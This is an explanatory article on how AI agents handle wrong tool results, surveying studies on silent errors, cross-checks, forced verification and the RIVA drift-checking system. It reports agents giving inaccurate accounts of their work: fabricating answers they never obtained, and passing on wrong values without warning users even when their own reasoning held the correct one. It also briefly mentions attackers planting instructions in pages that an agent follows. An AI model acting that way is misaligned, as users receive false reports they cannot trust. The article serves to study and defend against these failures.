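# Checking tool results before an AI agent acts on them: cross-checks, tool-call records and independent constraints

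## What tool results are and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using outside software functions called tools. Common tools search the web, query a database, read a server's logs or run code. An agent gets most of its information about the current state of the world from tools, and they sometimes return wrong answers that look normal. Checking tool results means testing what a tool returns before basing a decision on it.

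*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying cloud infrastructure, gives an example. An agent has to find out whether the machines in a network, called nodes, are running. Its tool, ping_node, takes a node's identifier, looks up the node's address in a table and sends a ping (a short message that asks for a reply) to that address. The addresses then change, perhaps because a router reassigns them after a network event or an operator edits the settings by hand in an emergency, and nobody updates the table. When the agent calls ping_node for node 1, an unrelated device at the old address replies, and the agent reports that node 1 is healthy, though it may be down. The tool ran as written, and nothing in its output points to a fault.

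### The agent loop

Most agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out for language models. The model alternates between reasoning in ordinary language and acting through tools. One turn of the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function, with its arguments. An example from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, names the tool "search" and passes it one argument, "otters".
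2. Software around the model, often called the harness, runs the function. The model itself executes nothing.
3. The function's output, the tool result, enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from.
4. The model writes its next step on the basis of everything now in the context, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

In the question-answering experiments of Yao and colleagues, the model could only search for a Wikipedia page and receive its first five sentences, look up a phrase within the page, or finish with an answer.

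Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark built on e-commerce workflows, write the same loop as three equations:

aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here q is the user's request, T is the set of tools and hₜ is the history up to step t. The agent A picks an action aₜ, the environment E returns an observation oₜ, and ⊕ means that the harness appends both to the history. In the last equation, the harness appends oₜ whether or not it is correct, so a wrong result becomes part of the input to every later action.

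*ReAct*-style agents can correct some of their errors by changing course when an observation contradicts the model's prediction. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, treats this as the main strength of the design. But it works only when the contradiction is visible. An operator who asks whether node 1 is healthy will usually expect a yes, and the faulty call returns one.

### Loud and silent errors

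A loud error is a failure that the tool reports, such as a timeout, a refused permission or a locked database. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) injects all three, among other faults, into a test environment. A loud error may still stop the task, but the agent can respond to it by retrying, switching to another tool or telling the user that the data is unavailable.

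A silent error is a result that looks normal but is wrong, stale or incomplete. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of such errors in language models. It traces a wrong output to the tool's input, the context in which the tool operates, or the tool itself. Malformed inputs tend to trigger an error message, but faults in the tool mostly do not. In the ping example, the input was right and the ping worked, so the outdated table is best seen as a fault in the context.

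Sun and colleagues also define when an error matters. If o is the tool's output and o* is the correct one, the agent needs to intervene only when the distance between them, d(o, o*), exceeds a tolerance ε beyond which task performance suffers. For example, if a robot's task concerns a tomato, an object detector that labels the tomato as an apple ruins the task, but mislabelling the bread nearby does no harm.

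Later definitions differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues define a silent error as a plausible result that fits the declared format and carries no failure signal, but differs from the correct result in a way that matters to the task. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) puts more weight on disclosure. It defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns too little information for the task, without the user or agent being told about the limitation. Suppose a service holds 10,000 records and returns the first 1,000. The agent can ask for the rest if the response is marked as partial, but the failure is silent if the agent passes the 1,000 on as "the records". This broader definition is more useful for checking, since an incomplete result can mislead as badly as a false one.

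*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transient faults, which clear on a second attempt, from permanent ones. Repeating a call can expose a silent error if the fault is transient, but if it is permanent, the call returns the same wrong value again, which may look like confirmation.

Agents are more likely to act on a bad tool result when the error is silent than when it is loud. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, agents reused the returned value in 42.2% of follow-ups to silent errors and in none of the follow-ups to loud ones.

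### Causes of silent errors

Plausible mistakes in a request can cause silent errors. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests containing such mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven of the APIs answered at least one of these requests with a success code and a result that did not match the request.

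A fault can enter at several points, because a result usually passes from a database through an API and then a wrapper, a thin layer of code that presents the service to the agent as a tool. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures in 15 scientific tools, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. They tested for faults that the tools' documentation and issue reports had already suggested, so these figures indicate where problems arise but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

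**Stale data.** A tool may answer from a cache, a stored copy of an earlier result, after the underlying data has changed. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists this among the faults of tool-using agents, describing a call that succeeds but returns an old snapshot. Occasionally the error is obvious, as when delayed inventory updates produce a negative stock count, an example from Zhu and colleagues. More often the old value still looks ordinary. Zhang and colleagues include staleness among their seven error types but leave it out of their benchmark, because an agent could recognise it only with earlier or dated evidence that the test does not provide.

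**Truncated rows.** In one run by Kaynar and colleagues, a read returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Page-size limits can also truncate results in live services. When Dip and colleagues requested more records per page than the service allowed, 6 of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer records without an error.

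**Changed units or identifiers.** ChIP-Atlas, a database of gene-regulation experiments, scores its findings as −10 × log₁₀(Q), where a smaller Q means stronger statistical significance. A score of 50 therefore means a Q of 0.00001. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, an agent received valid scores but described them as general confidence scores, so the answer lost their scale. Identifiers can also change meaning. In the ping example, "1" remained a valid label, but the address behind it came to belong to another device.

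An empty result may mean that nothing matches, or that the service did not recognise the query. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The value "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none. Both responses carried HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success. An agent that used "vice_president" could easily report that no such people exist. The *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) gives a related example, in which a response carries the success code but its text reads "Service under maintenance".

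**Ignored conditions.** The same people-search service expected company-size ranges in the form "51,200". When Li and colleagues wrote "51-200", the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. They consider this more dangerous than an empty result, which might make a careful reader suspicious. In the probes by Dip and colleagues, ignored filters inflated counts by up to 691 times.

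Some tool results are accurate but describe the wrong thing. The search function of ChIP-Atlas returns similar matches as well as exact ones, and Singh and colleagues found a case in which it could not distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form. An agent using these results may draw the wrong conclusion about the molecule even if each record is correct.

**Deliberate tampering.** An attacker may alter a value, or plant text in a web page or document that the model then follows as an instruction. *AgentRobustBench* includes planted instructions among its faults. Unlike accidental errors, tampered results can be designed to pass the agent's checks if the attacker knows how those checks work.

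### Well formed, executed and true

Three questions about a tool call are easy to confuse: whether the call was well formed, whether the tool ran, and whether the result is true. Existing software deals mainly with malformed calls and failed runs. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a failed API request. According to the protocol's developer page *Errors*, the model can read a tool execution error and recover from it, while a protocol error never reaches the model. Neither type of error indicates whether a successful result is correct.

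Better tool descriptions can turn some silent errors into explicit ones. A schema is a machine-readable statement of the arguments a tool accepts. Software can reject calls that violate the schema, but it can't enforce rules the schema leaves out. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions and found that 15.2% declared a machine-checkable constraint. They then sent altered values to live services from 27 vendors, through an intermediary with which they are affiliated. Excluding values that the services interpreted correctly, all 111 cases with a machine-checkable rule produced an explicit error. When the rule was stated only in the text of the documentation, 44 of 61 cases failed silently.

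Strict schemas are therefore useful, but they do not show whether a result is true. The call to ping_node would satisfy any reasonable schema. Whether a result is true also depends on the question the agent set out to answer. Zero may be the correct number of records labeled "vice_president", but it is still a false answer to a question about vice presidents.

### The kinds of check and their failure surfaces

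Three kinds of check test whether a tool result is true or whether the agent used it correctly. A cross-check compares results for the same fact obtained by different routes. Each route consists of a source, the code that reads it and the interface that returns the result. A tool-call history records each call, its arguments, its result and what the agent took the result to show, so that someone can compare a later claim with what the tools returned. An independent constraint is a condition that a correct result must meet, known from somewhere other than the tool being checked.

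Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of server logs, which an agent can read in two ways. It can call a get_logs tool built on the command-line program for Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across many machines, or it can open the log files directly. A stronger form of tool-call record is the receipt, in which the software that ran the tool signs a statement that a given call returned a given result. Dip and colleagues give a simple constraint for counts: the number of records that meet a condition and the number that do not must add up to the total. If a catalogue has 400 records and the API ignores the filter, it returns 400 for "human" and 400 for "not human". These add up to 800 instead of 400, which reveals the fault.

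Checks can go wrong too. A check's failure surface is everything whose failure would make the check give the wrong verdict. Suppose the agent in the ping example confirms its finding with a second tool that sends node 1 a message. If the second tool uses the same address table, it reaches the same wrong machine, and the two results agree. The table is part of the lineage of both results, the chain of sources and processing steps that produced each one. The error in the table is a common cause, a single fault that makes several results or checks wrong at once. A receipt would not help much either, because it would prove only that ping_node ran for node 1 and received a reply, not that the reply came from node 1.

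The count rule can miss errors and raise false alarms. An API that matches the beginnings of words might return "lungfish" in a search for "lung", and the matching and non-matching records would still add up to the total. When Dip and colleagues simulated a fault of this type on 36 tasks, 32 counts were wrong and the check flagged none of them. The rule can also reject a correct count, for instance if the total changes between queries.

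After the checks have run, a gate accepts, blocks or defers the action. Even a correct result can go out of date between the check and the action. A booking agent may confirm that one seat is left and lose it to another customer a second later. An atomic guard tests the condition inside the same database transaction that makes the change, so the booking goes through only if the seat is still free.

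## How agents treat wrong results when nothing else checks them

In 2024 Sun and colleagues gave five language models the output of a broken calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification, and their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best results without a calculator.

Work from 2026 extends this test to newer models that write their own tool calls. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned:

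- In the search task, agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support one fixed wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
- In the sub-agent task, agents summarised documents by delegating the reading to a second language model, the sub-agent. It returned a five-sentence summary in which one main claim was false.
- In the code task, agents ran Python to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The test software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems it also reversed the sign.

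### How often wrong results reach the answer

Yang and colleagues report an adoption rate and an override rate. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer uses the wrong content, out of all runs in which that content reached the agent. A high adoption rate does not by itself show misplaced trust, since people give agents tools to supply what the model does not know. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts, so it measures how often a wrong result replaces an answer the model could have given.

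The means across the 14 models, for plausible errors, were:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The code results are the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. The models could solve most of these problems alone, yet a wrong tool output replaced a correct answer about a third of the time. This override rate was between 49.1% and 60.2% for the four GPT models, although they solved at least 85% of the problems without the tool.

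The search results are harder to judge because repeated searches kept returning the same wrong answer, and a careful person might also give up a memory that several web pages contradict, especially if the fact could have changed. But the override rate was nearly as high for facts that never change (53.9%) as for facts that change fast (56.1%). Without a tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

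Agents adopted fewer wrong results when the error was easy to see. When the search results gave an answer of the wrong kind, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it only 12.6% of the time. In the code task, they adopted 14.7% of plausible errors that reversed the sign and 56.3% of those that kept it. They adopted wrong sums 13.0% of the time and wrong logarithms 57.1% of the time. Agents seem to mostly reject a wrong number when it is obviously impossible or when they can easily work out the right one, which is also when they least need the tool.

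Resistance to errors in one tool did not carry over to the others. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the plausible errors in the code task but 67.7% of those in search.

Yang and colleagues also tested four models they class as frontier models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) on 90 of the search questions. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%, so the problem affects frontier models as well as small ones. The sample is too small to rank the four, because the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate alone runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Newer models may do better.

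Errors lowered accuracy more when a task needed two tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. Mean accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results. It fell to 19.8% when search and code were both wrong, and to 26.2% when the sub-agent and code were both wrong.

An agent can do worse with wrong tool results than with none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept the prompt and the agent loop the same and changed only what the search tool returned. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct results, 22.3 when the tool returned no evidence and 4.7 when it returned passages from the wrong pages. GPT-4o, a stronger model, fell from 52.7 without evidence to 2.8 with the wrong passages. The harm depended on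 the error persisting, as Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1 when only the first search was misleading.

### Doubts that do not change the answer

Yang and colleagues found that only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted wrong content in the search and code tasks included a warning to the user. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without that model the figure was 1.5%.

A model's reasoning can mention a problem with a result even when the model doesn't warn the user. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two Qwen models that expose their full reasoning adopted a plausible error. In the code task, Qwen3-30B-Think mentioned a conflict or a problem with the result in 312 of 355 such runs. In 259 of them, its reasoning contained the correct value. It still gave the wrong value in all 355 runs and never warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B-Think mentioned a conflict in 96.0%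 of its runs and the correct value in 64.2%.

These figures may not hold for other models. The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and the two GPT models' summaries rarely mentioned a conflict. Some of the counted conflicts were also remarks about rounding and formatting, not doubts about the wrong value. Still, the Qwen traces show that an agent can have the right answer in its reasoning and report a different one.

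Measurements inside the models suggest something similar. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of three models just after the first code result arrived. Among the results that a model went on to accept, the probes separated correct from wrong with scores between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction associated with wrong results, the models adopted results less often in some settings, but at the strongest setting all three lost accuracy even when the tool was correct.

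Six models also adopted a wrong code output more often when it came from a tool call (40.2% of the time) than when the user stated it (1.8%). Trust in tools may not explain the whole gap, because the two conditions differed in other ways. For example, the prompt in the tool condition told the model to use the tool to solve the problem. Still, the gap shows that good judgement about text in a prompt is weak evidence of good judgement about tool results.

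Agents may also fail to check whether a tool's result is flagged as unreliable, even when the tool can provide that information. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a trained prediction model as a tool for sorting research papers into subject areas. The agent could request a label and, in a separate call, an anomaly score meant to flag papers whose label might be wrong. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the tool's label between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time. It could make up to six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made only one, for the label, and never requested the score. Agreement rose with model size, from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion. These models are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

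### Reactions to loud and silent errors

The adoption rate describes the final answer. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, studied an earlier point, when the faulty result arrives. The study ran 1,920 trials of six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as file systems, travel booking and share trading. In most trials, software between the agent and its tools introduced one of four faults:

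- a timeout;
- a missing tool;
- a renamed parameter, which made the tool reject the call;
- a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

The wrong value is a silent error, and the other three are loud. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It read the call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there had been a fault.

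Agents treated loud errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and silent errors in 58.8%. They also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. The rates for the three loud errors were within a percentage point of one another, although these errors call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result.

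The 26.8% matters because an agent that mentions a problem has not necessarily found the planted error. Some of the reactions to silent errors would have occurred anyway. A rough correction is possible if one assumes that an agent reports a problem at a background rate b whatever the tool returns, and independently notices a real fault with probability d. The observed rate p is then

p = b + (1 − b)d, so d = (p − b)/(1 − b).

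With b = 0.268, d is about 0.44 for silent errors and 0.88 for loud ones. This estimate relies on the simplifying assumption of independence, but it suggests that agents caught fewer than half of the silent errors. Because of the background rate, a system that paused whenever the agent voiced a concern would also have paused needlessly on about a quarter of the successful calls.

Silent errors had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. After a silent error, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within normal variation. Kraishan argues that when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes the agent's report but not its actions on the system. A test that checks only the final state could therefore miss a false report to the user.

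Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with instruct models from the same three families. Across all faults, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat the result as a problem and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Recovery did not differ reliably. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and was not statistically reliable for DeepSeek. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

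Yang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. The reasoning versions of both Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors with all three tools. In the code task, the larger model's adoption rate was 19.2% with reasoning and 37.9% without. The studies' different measures may explain the apparent conflict. If a reasoning model rejects a value in its private reasoning but doesn't say so, Kraishan would count that as a failure to notice, while Yang and colleagues would count it as a success. Neither study tested this explanation.

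### Whether instructions are enough

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. Under "Compare", the agent had to compare the result with its own knowledge and the task's constraints. Under "Verify", it had to respond to a conflict with one substantially different check instead of repeating the request. Under "Disclose", it had to report conflicting evidence to the user.

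Without these instructions, the six models had mean adoption rates of 75.4% in search, 39.0% with the sub-agent and 40.2% with code. The instructions changed the rates by the following numbers of percentage points, measured on matched items:

| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 | −9.8 | −9.0 |
| Verify | −4.0 | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | −2.9 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

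"Compare" also made agents less accurate when the tool was right, by 3.3 points in search and 4.5 with the sub-agent. "Verify" did not, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. With "Verify", agents still adopted wrong results at rates of 70.0% in search, 35.2% with the sub-agent and 30.4% with code.

The design of the test probably limited what "Verify" could achieve, because an agent told to verify a result still needs another way to check it. A second search returned the same wrong answer, and asking the sub-agent for the same document again returned the same summary. The instruction helped most in the code task, perhaps because the model could often work out the answer itself.

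The averages also hide large differences between models. In the code task, "Verify" reduced adoption by 29.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano and made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B.

Reliability labels had a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues attached labels to the altered search results and told the models to consider them. A "low" reliability label reduced adoption by 4.0 points compared with no label, and a "high" label made no clear difference. When labels named the source, mean adoption was almost the same for Reuters (72.2%) as for Reddit (72.0%). Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no significant effect. The test labelled only wrong results, so it does not show whether a "low" label would make agents reject correct ones. A real system would also need something other than the agent to decide which results to label "low".

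Kraishan added one line to the prompt, asking the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. The rate at which the agent noticed errors rose by 0.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for its reasoning version, but neither change was statistically significant. For silent errors alone, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Several differences between the studies could explain why one found an effect and the other did not:

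- **Wording.** "Verify" names the grounds for suspicion and calls for a different kind of check. Kraishan's line asks only for a brief look. The rest of that prompt also told agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have encouraged them to move on.
- **Task.** Most of the tasks in Yang and colleagues' intervention tests turn on one fact, claim or number. Kraishan's agents had to spot a wrong value partway through a longer job.
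- **Measure.** An instruction could improve the final answer without making the agent say that anything was wrong. Yang and colleagues would record the improvement and Kraishan would not.
- **Models.** Kraishan tested the line on one pair of Claude models. None of the six models in Yang and colleagues' prompt test was a Claude model, and some of those six did not respond either.

The results may not conflict. Kraishan's test statistics imply 95% intervals of roughly −3 to +5 points for the instruct model and −3 to +8 for the reasoning model, and both include an improvement as small as the one "Verify" produced in search. The safest reading is that instructions of this kind can help, but the benefit is small and hard to predict for a given model.

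Results looked better in an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, who told models that the calculator could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. Kraishan suggests that these models did better because they judged a single output on request and didn't have to carry out a plan at the same time. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, the warning made the smaller models reject many correct answers too.

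Training did not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on search tasks. The most consistent method trained models to prefer responses that resisted a wrong result, and it reduced adoption of wrong results by 1.1 to 4.8 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful runs, including some that resisted wrong results, increased its adoption by 9.7 points. The training sets were small (327 pairs of responses for the first method and 258 examples for the second), so larger ones might work better.

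### Forcing a check

Software around the model can make a check compulsory. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested this on 31 mathematics problems, with at most one wrong tool result in each trial. In the compulsory version, the software intercepted the agent's first answer, told the agent to check its reasoning and tool use, and required it to submit again. Accuracy on the trials with a wrong result rose from 72.4% to 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 81.5% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5. In two other versions, the agent could choose to call a separate verifier, and accuracy was between 79.3% and 84.6%.

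The agents usually skipped the optional verifiers, calling one in 7 of 54 trials and the other in 19 of 55. When they called one, the final answer was nearly always correct. That may overstate how good the verifiers were, because an agent may ask for help mainly when an error is already obvious. With the compulsory check, each model wrongly challenged a correct result in only 1 of 31 fault-free trials.

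The perfect scores probably would not carry over to harder conditions. The problems were easy enough for the models to solve without tools. The faults were also temporary, so in 11 of the 55 compulsory trials the agent repeated the call and received the correct value. Repeating the call would not fix a persistent fault such as a stale address table, which would return the same wrong address.

After an agent rejects a wrong result, it needs another way to obtain the fact. Kaynar and colleagues found that in some runs with tool faults, agents made up a specific answer they had never obtained. Zhang, Wan and colleagues show that even a reliable filter may help little. They ran each query twice and withheld the result unless the two responses were similar. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, this filter let through none of the wrong results. When 70% of results were wrong, it raised the F1 score by only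 5.9 points, about the same as a prompt to be sceptical. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter lowered the score by 4.8 points. Once the filter had withheld a result, the model had to rely on its own knowledge, which was often poor.

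## Cross-checking a result by a second route

A cross-check gives an agent that doubts a tool result a second way to obtain the fact. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the property to establish, such as "node 1 is reachable".
2. Obtain it by one route and note the time.
3. Choose a second route that uses a different source and different code.
4. Convert both results to the same units, time and scope, then compare them.
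5. Record the outcome as agreement, contradiction or no comparison.

### Stating the property

The property should name the thing measured, the quantity, the unit, the period and any filters, because the comparison can't catch an error in something the property leaves out. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) describe an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the tool returns Store A with the same figure. If the agent checks only that the highest revenue was $450,000, a sound second route will confirm the figure and the wrong store will stay in the answer. The property to check is "Store A had the highest revenue, at $450,000".

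Tao and Yin planted several kinds of error in data-analysis tasks and averaged the results over nine combinations of model and agent software. After a swapped label, agents ran a fresh check in 21% of runs with the error and recovered in 21% of them. After an outdated description of the data, they checked in 67% of runs and recovered in 65% of runs. The low recovery rate for swapped labels therefore seems to come mostly from a lack of checking. The tools in this test returned correct data after the first error, so even a simple check would usually have found the error.

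### Why repeating the call is not enough

Repeating a tool call uses the same source, code and interface, so it can reveal a fault only if the fault clears between calls.

Tao and Yin isolated this effect with 24 tasks on three public tables. They gave each second attempt either correct data or the same corrupted data as the first, and ran each version twice per task. With correct data, agents that started again got 48 of 48 answers right, and agents that reviewed their first attempt got 47. With corrupted data, neither group got any right.

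Dip and colleagues found the same pattern when they sent every call twice and used the second response. When faults affected only the first call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% under SilentGuard, the researchers' own system for checking results against fixed rules. When faults persisted, 74.4% of answers were wrong with repeated calls, compared with 74.0% with no checks. Sending every call twice also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

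Agents often repeat calls anyway. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found in one model's reasoning traces that the model repeatedly treated failed calls as errors in its arguments, then either resent the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. This is reasonable if the failure is temporary, but Chen, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Bench2Robust* (2026) that the agent may need a different tool, or may have to hand the task over because no working tool is left.

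Repeating a call once is an easy way to check for temporary faults, provided the call only reads data. If the result stays the same, it is stable but could still be wrong.

### Choosing the second route

How much a second attempt can reveal depends on what it changes:

| Second attempt | What changes | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same call | The time | Temporary faults | Lasting faults |
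| A different query to the same API | The query | Mistakes in one query | Bad data and bugs that affect both queries |
| A direct read of the data behind a wrapper | The code and interface | Faults in the wrapper | Errors in the data |
| A separate source, read by separate code | The whole route | Most faults in either route | Faults in anything the routes share |

The server-log example from Abuzakuk and colleagues, in which an agent reads logs through the get_logs wrapper or opens the files directly, belongs in the third row. If a small configuration change broke the wrapper but left the files readable, the direct read would expose the fault. But if the application has stopped writing to its log, both routes will return the same incomplete record. Sending the application a request or reading its performance measurements would be a better second route for checking whether it is working.

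A different query to the same API can be a weak check. Dip and colleagues tested auto-repair, a version of their software that responded to a suspicious count by counting again in another way through the same API. On the faults they designed it for, it returned the correct count 57.3% of the time. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 36 counting tasks on each. Auto-repair got all 36 counts right for a fault in which the API skipped some records while paging through a list. For another fault, called "partial shard" (a shard is one piece of a split database), it got 34 counts wrong, compared with 20 when nothing checked them. Across the six faults, it marked 49 wrong counts as verified.

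Tools that look like alternatives may also share their data. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues added five alternative tools to a simulated shop, including a product search by name that could replace a lookup of product details. These tools are useful when the usual one is down, but all five query the same data as the originals. If a price in the database is wrong, the name search and the details lookup will both return the wrong price. An agent designer therefore needs to know each tool's data source and code, since it is hard to tell either from a tool's name.

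Checking a result by a second route takes time. In the tests by Tao and Yin, runs with injected errors averaged 16.9 seconds with one attempt and 35.9 seconds with two. It makes sense to reserve cross-checks for facts that could change a decision.

### Comparing the results

Two correct results can look different. Suppose one tool reports that a program used 1.2 GB of memory at 14:00 UTC, and another reports 1,144 MiB at 16:00 local time in Paris in July. The memory figures are 1,200,000,000 and 1,199,570,944 bytes, a difference of 0.04%, and the two times are the same. The results agree if the task tolerates an error of 0.1%. The designer should choose this tolerance before seeing the results, because otherwise an agent can explain away almost any difference as rounding.

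Results read at different times are harder to reconcile, especially when the underlying value keeps changing. The time gap can make correct results disagree, but it can also hide a fault. Dip and colleagues tested whether an API applied a filter by changing the filter's value and checking that the count changed too, since an unchanged count suggests that the API ignored the filter. Four wrong answers passed because the live total happened to change slightly between the two queries. An agent can guard against such changes by reading the first route again after the second. If the first route's two readings match, a change in between is unlikely to explain a disagreement with the second route.

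The comparison then has one of three outcomes:

- **Agreement.** The results match within the tolerance. This makes a fault in only one of the routes unlikely, but it says little about faults in anything they share.
- **Contradiction.** At least one result is wrong, or the routes measured different things. The comparison alone doesn't show which, and a later section covers how to resolve it.
- **No comparison.** One route failed, returned nothing usable or answered a different question. The property remains unchecked.

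An empty result may belong to any of the three outcomes. An empty error log could mean that there were no errors or that the log reader is broken. To tell which, the agent can query the same tool for an entry that certainly exists, such as the application's start-up message. If the tool doesn't return that either, the outcome is "no comparison".

Ordinary code should compare the results when they are numbers, dates or identifiers. A model may collect a second result and still use the first. Yang and colleagues found that agents often made more tool calls when results were wrong, but still passed on the wrong content. In another experiment, Tao and Yin made errors recur at random and examined 1,572 runs in which agents had two attempts at each task. In 101 of these runs, the agent checked a wrong result and adopted it anyway. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check had also returned corrupted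 data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, although that data may not have been enough to settle the question.

### How RIVA works

RIVA, which Abuzakuk and colleagues described in a March 2026 preprint, relies on cross-checks to detect configuration drift, which occurs when a cloud system no longer matches the specification engineers used to deploy it. The designers' main assumption is that several independent tools are very unlikely to fail in the same way.

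RIVA divides the work between two language-model agents. The verifier agent reads the specification and decides what to check. The tool generation agent chooses and runs the tools. Both can read a shared history of tool results grouped by property, where each property corresponds to a line in the specification. A setting called K determines how many different tools must return results for a property before the verifier may reach a conclusion.

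A check runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a property, such as the reachability of node 1, and looks it up in the history.
2. If the history holds fewer than K results for that property, the verifier asks the tool generation agent for another.
3. The tool generation agent looks up which tools it has already used for the property and picks a new one.
4. It runs the tool. If the call fails because of a wrong argument or a syntax error, it corrects the call and tries again.
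5. It adds a record to the history with the command, the result and a short analysis of what the result shows about the property.
6. The verifier reads the record and decides whether to continue with this property or move to another.
7. Once the property has K records, the verifier decides by majority vote. If there is no majority, the property stays unresolved.

The verifier can stop checking a property before it has K records, but it can't then treat that property as confirmed or refuted. This prevents it from settling on the first plausible result but still lets it change its plan.

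Abuzakuk and colleagues describe the majority vote in the version they published in April. In the preprint, the verifier makes the judgement. Both versions report the same success rates. With K = 2, a majority requires both results to agree, so one faulty tool should leave the property unresolved unless the verifier discounts its output.

RIVA's rule requires different tools, but two different tools can still reach a result by the same route. RIVA's example for K = 2, ping_node and send_message, would satisfy the rule even if both tools relied on the same outdated address table.

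### The test on AIOpsLab

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a benchmark for agents that operate cloud systems. The benchmark runs working applications, such as a hotel reservation service, and introduces faults for an agent to investigate (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025, *AIOpsLab*). The RIVA test used three of the benchmark's four task types: deciding whether something is wrong (detection), finding where the fault is (localization) and identifying its cause (analysis). It left out repairing the fault (mitigation).

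The comparison agent followed the *ReAct* pattern. Both systems used the model gpt-oss:120b and could take up to 45 steps, a limit that RIVA's two agents shared. The researchers ran each task five times. To simulate a silent error, they made one of two tools, get_logs or read_metrics, return an empty string.

The success rates were:

| Condition | ReAct | RIVA, K = 1 | RIVA, K = 2 | RIVA, K = 3 |
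|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tools | 28.00% | 27.67% | 43.75% | 0% |
| Faulty get_logs | 25.93% | 24.80% | 46.67% | 0% |
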